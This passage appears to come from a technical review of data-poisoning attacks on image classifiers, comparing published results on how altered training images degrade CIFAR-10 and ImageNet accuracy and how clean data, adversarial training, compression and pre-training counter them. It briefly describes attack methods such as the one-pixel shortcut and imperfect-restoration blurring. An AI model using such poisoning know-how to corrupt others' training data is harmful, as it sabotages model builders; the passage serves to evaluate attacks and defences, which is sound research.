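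When Fowl and colleagues altered images of dogs so that the original network classified them as cats, a new network trained on those images learned to classify unaltered images of cats as dogs. The changes contained real cat features with the wrong label, rather than a meaningless pattern. This would explain why accuracy could fall below the 10% expected from guessing. As a check, they replaced each altered image's label with the class the original network assigned to it, and the new network's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

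### What happens when some images stay clean

The damage almost disappears when part of the training set is clean. The table gives the test accuracy Fowl and colleagues measured after training on the clean part alone and after adding the altered images.

| Share left clean | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, with altered images | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
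| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

When 10% of the images are clean, there are nine altered images for every clean one, a poison fraction of 900%. Even then, training on all the images gave slightly higher accuracy than training on the clean ones alone.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, found the same with eight methods on CIFAR-10. When 80% of the images were altered, accuracy was between 85.70% and 88.11%, while training on only the clean 20% gave 77.36%. That baseline is about ten points lower than Fowl and colleagues' figure for the same share of clean data, so part of the apparent benefit of including the altered images may come from how Huang and colleagues trained the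 network on the smaller set.

The attacker supplied far more altered images than there were clean ones, so a shortage of poison can't fully explain these results. They fit better with the idea that networks can absorb bad examples. A network can use the shortcut to fit the altered images, but it has to learn real features to fit the clean images, where the shortcut doesn't work. However, these attacks are designed to leave the network nothing useful to learn, whereas Gradient Canceling is designed to outweigh clean data. The failure of these attacks on mixed data therefore doesn't show that every attack with that much poison would fail.

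The effect of poisoning also depends on which images stay clean. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered every training image of the people they wanted to protect and left everyone else's clean. Accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%. Clean images of other people apparently do little to correct what the network learns from a person's altered images. This agrees with the label-noise experiments, in which wrong labels did much more harm when concentrated among similar images.

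### How durable the damage is

If a network fails because it learned a shortcut, a training method that hides the shortcut should restore its accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after altering all the training images. Self-supervised training first learns features without labels, then trains a linear classifier on them. Adversarial training changes the images during training to raise the network's loss, so that the network can't depend on tiny details. Compression converts the images to greyscale and saves them as low-quality JPEGs.

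| Attack | Standard training | Self-supervised | Adversarial training | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 90.55% | 89.57% | 82.40% |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.53% | 88.45% | 89.31% | 82.12% |
| Fowl and colleagues' method | 12.45% | 75.77% | 85.67% | 81.10% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 27.24% | 87.79% | 20.10% | 72.14% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 43.24% | 32.21% | 29.42% |

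Most of the older attacks lost nearly all their effect under at least one of these methods. The one-pixel shortcut, which changes the same pixel in every image of a class, still worked under adversarial training but not under the other two. Hapuarachchi and Xiong got similar results for adversarial training with a different network, VGG19. Accuracy was about 85% on clean data and 85.11% with Fowl and colleagues' method, but 12.20% with the one-pixel shortcut.

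Huang and colleagues' imperfect restoration was the most durable attack. It blurs the images of each class with a different random filter, then applies a second filter that undoes the blur as well as it can. This leaves a faint trace, specific to the class, across the whole image. Even with the most effective countermeasure they tried, the network reached only 43.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This durability also depends on control of the whole training set. When a fifth of the images were clean, accuracy under the same attack was 85.70%.

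Pre-training on clean images also weakens shortcuts, but the size of the effect varies between studies. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a pre-trained ResNet-50 on altered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 76.56% when the images were altered with Fowl and colleagues' method and 30.76% when they were altered with error-minimising noise. Lu and colleagues tested error-minimising noise on their own pre-trained extractors and compared the results with published figures for networks trained from random weights.

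| Training on images with error-minimising noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 94.77% | 19.93% | 74.84 |
| From pre-trained weights, all layers trainable | 95.22% | 68.79% | 26.43 |
| Frozen pre-trained layers, linear head only | 89.71% | 82.16% | 7.55 |

These figures are for ResNet-18 in the fine-tuning version, and the transfer version gave nearly the same drops. Here the deep network trained from scratch loses almost ten times as much accuracy as the convex classifier. Shortcut attacks lower accuracy by changing which features a network learns, but a frozen extractor has already learned its features from clean images.

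The comparison doesn't show that linear models resist shortcuts in general. A linear model trained directly on pixels has no clean pre-training to rely on, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong's logistic regression fitted the error-minimising images almost perfectly. Comparing it with a deep network would require its accuracy on clean test images, which we can't infer from its training accuracy.
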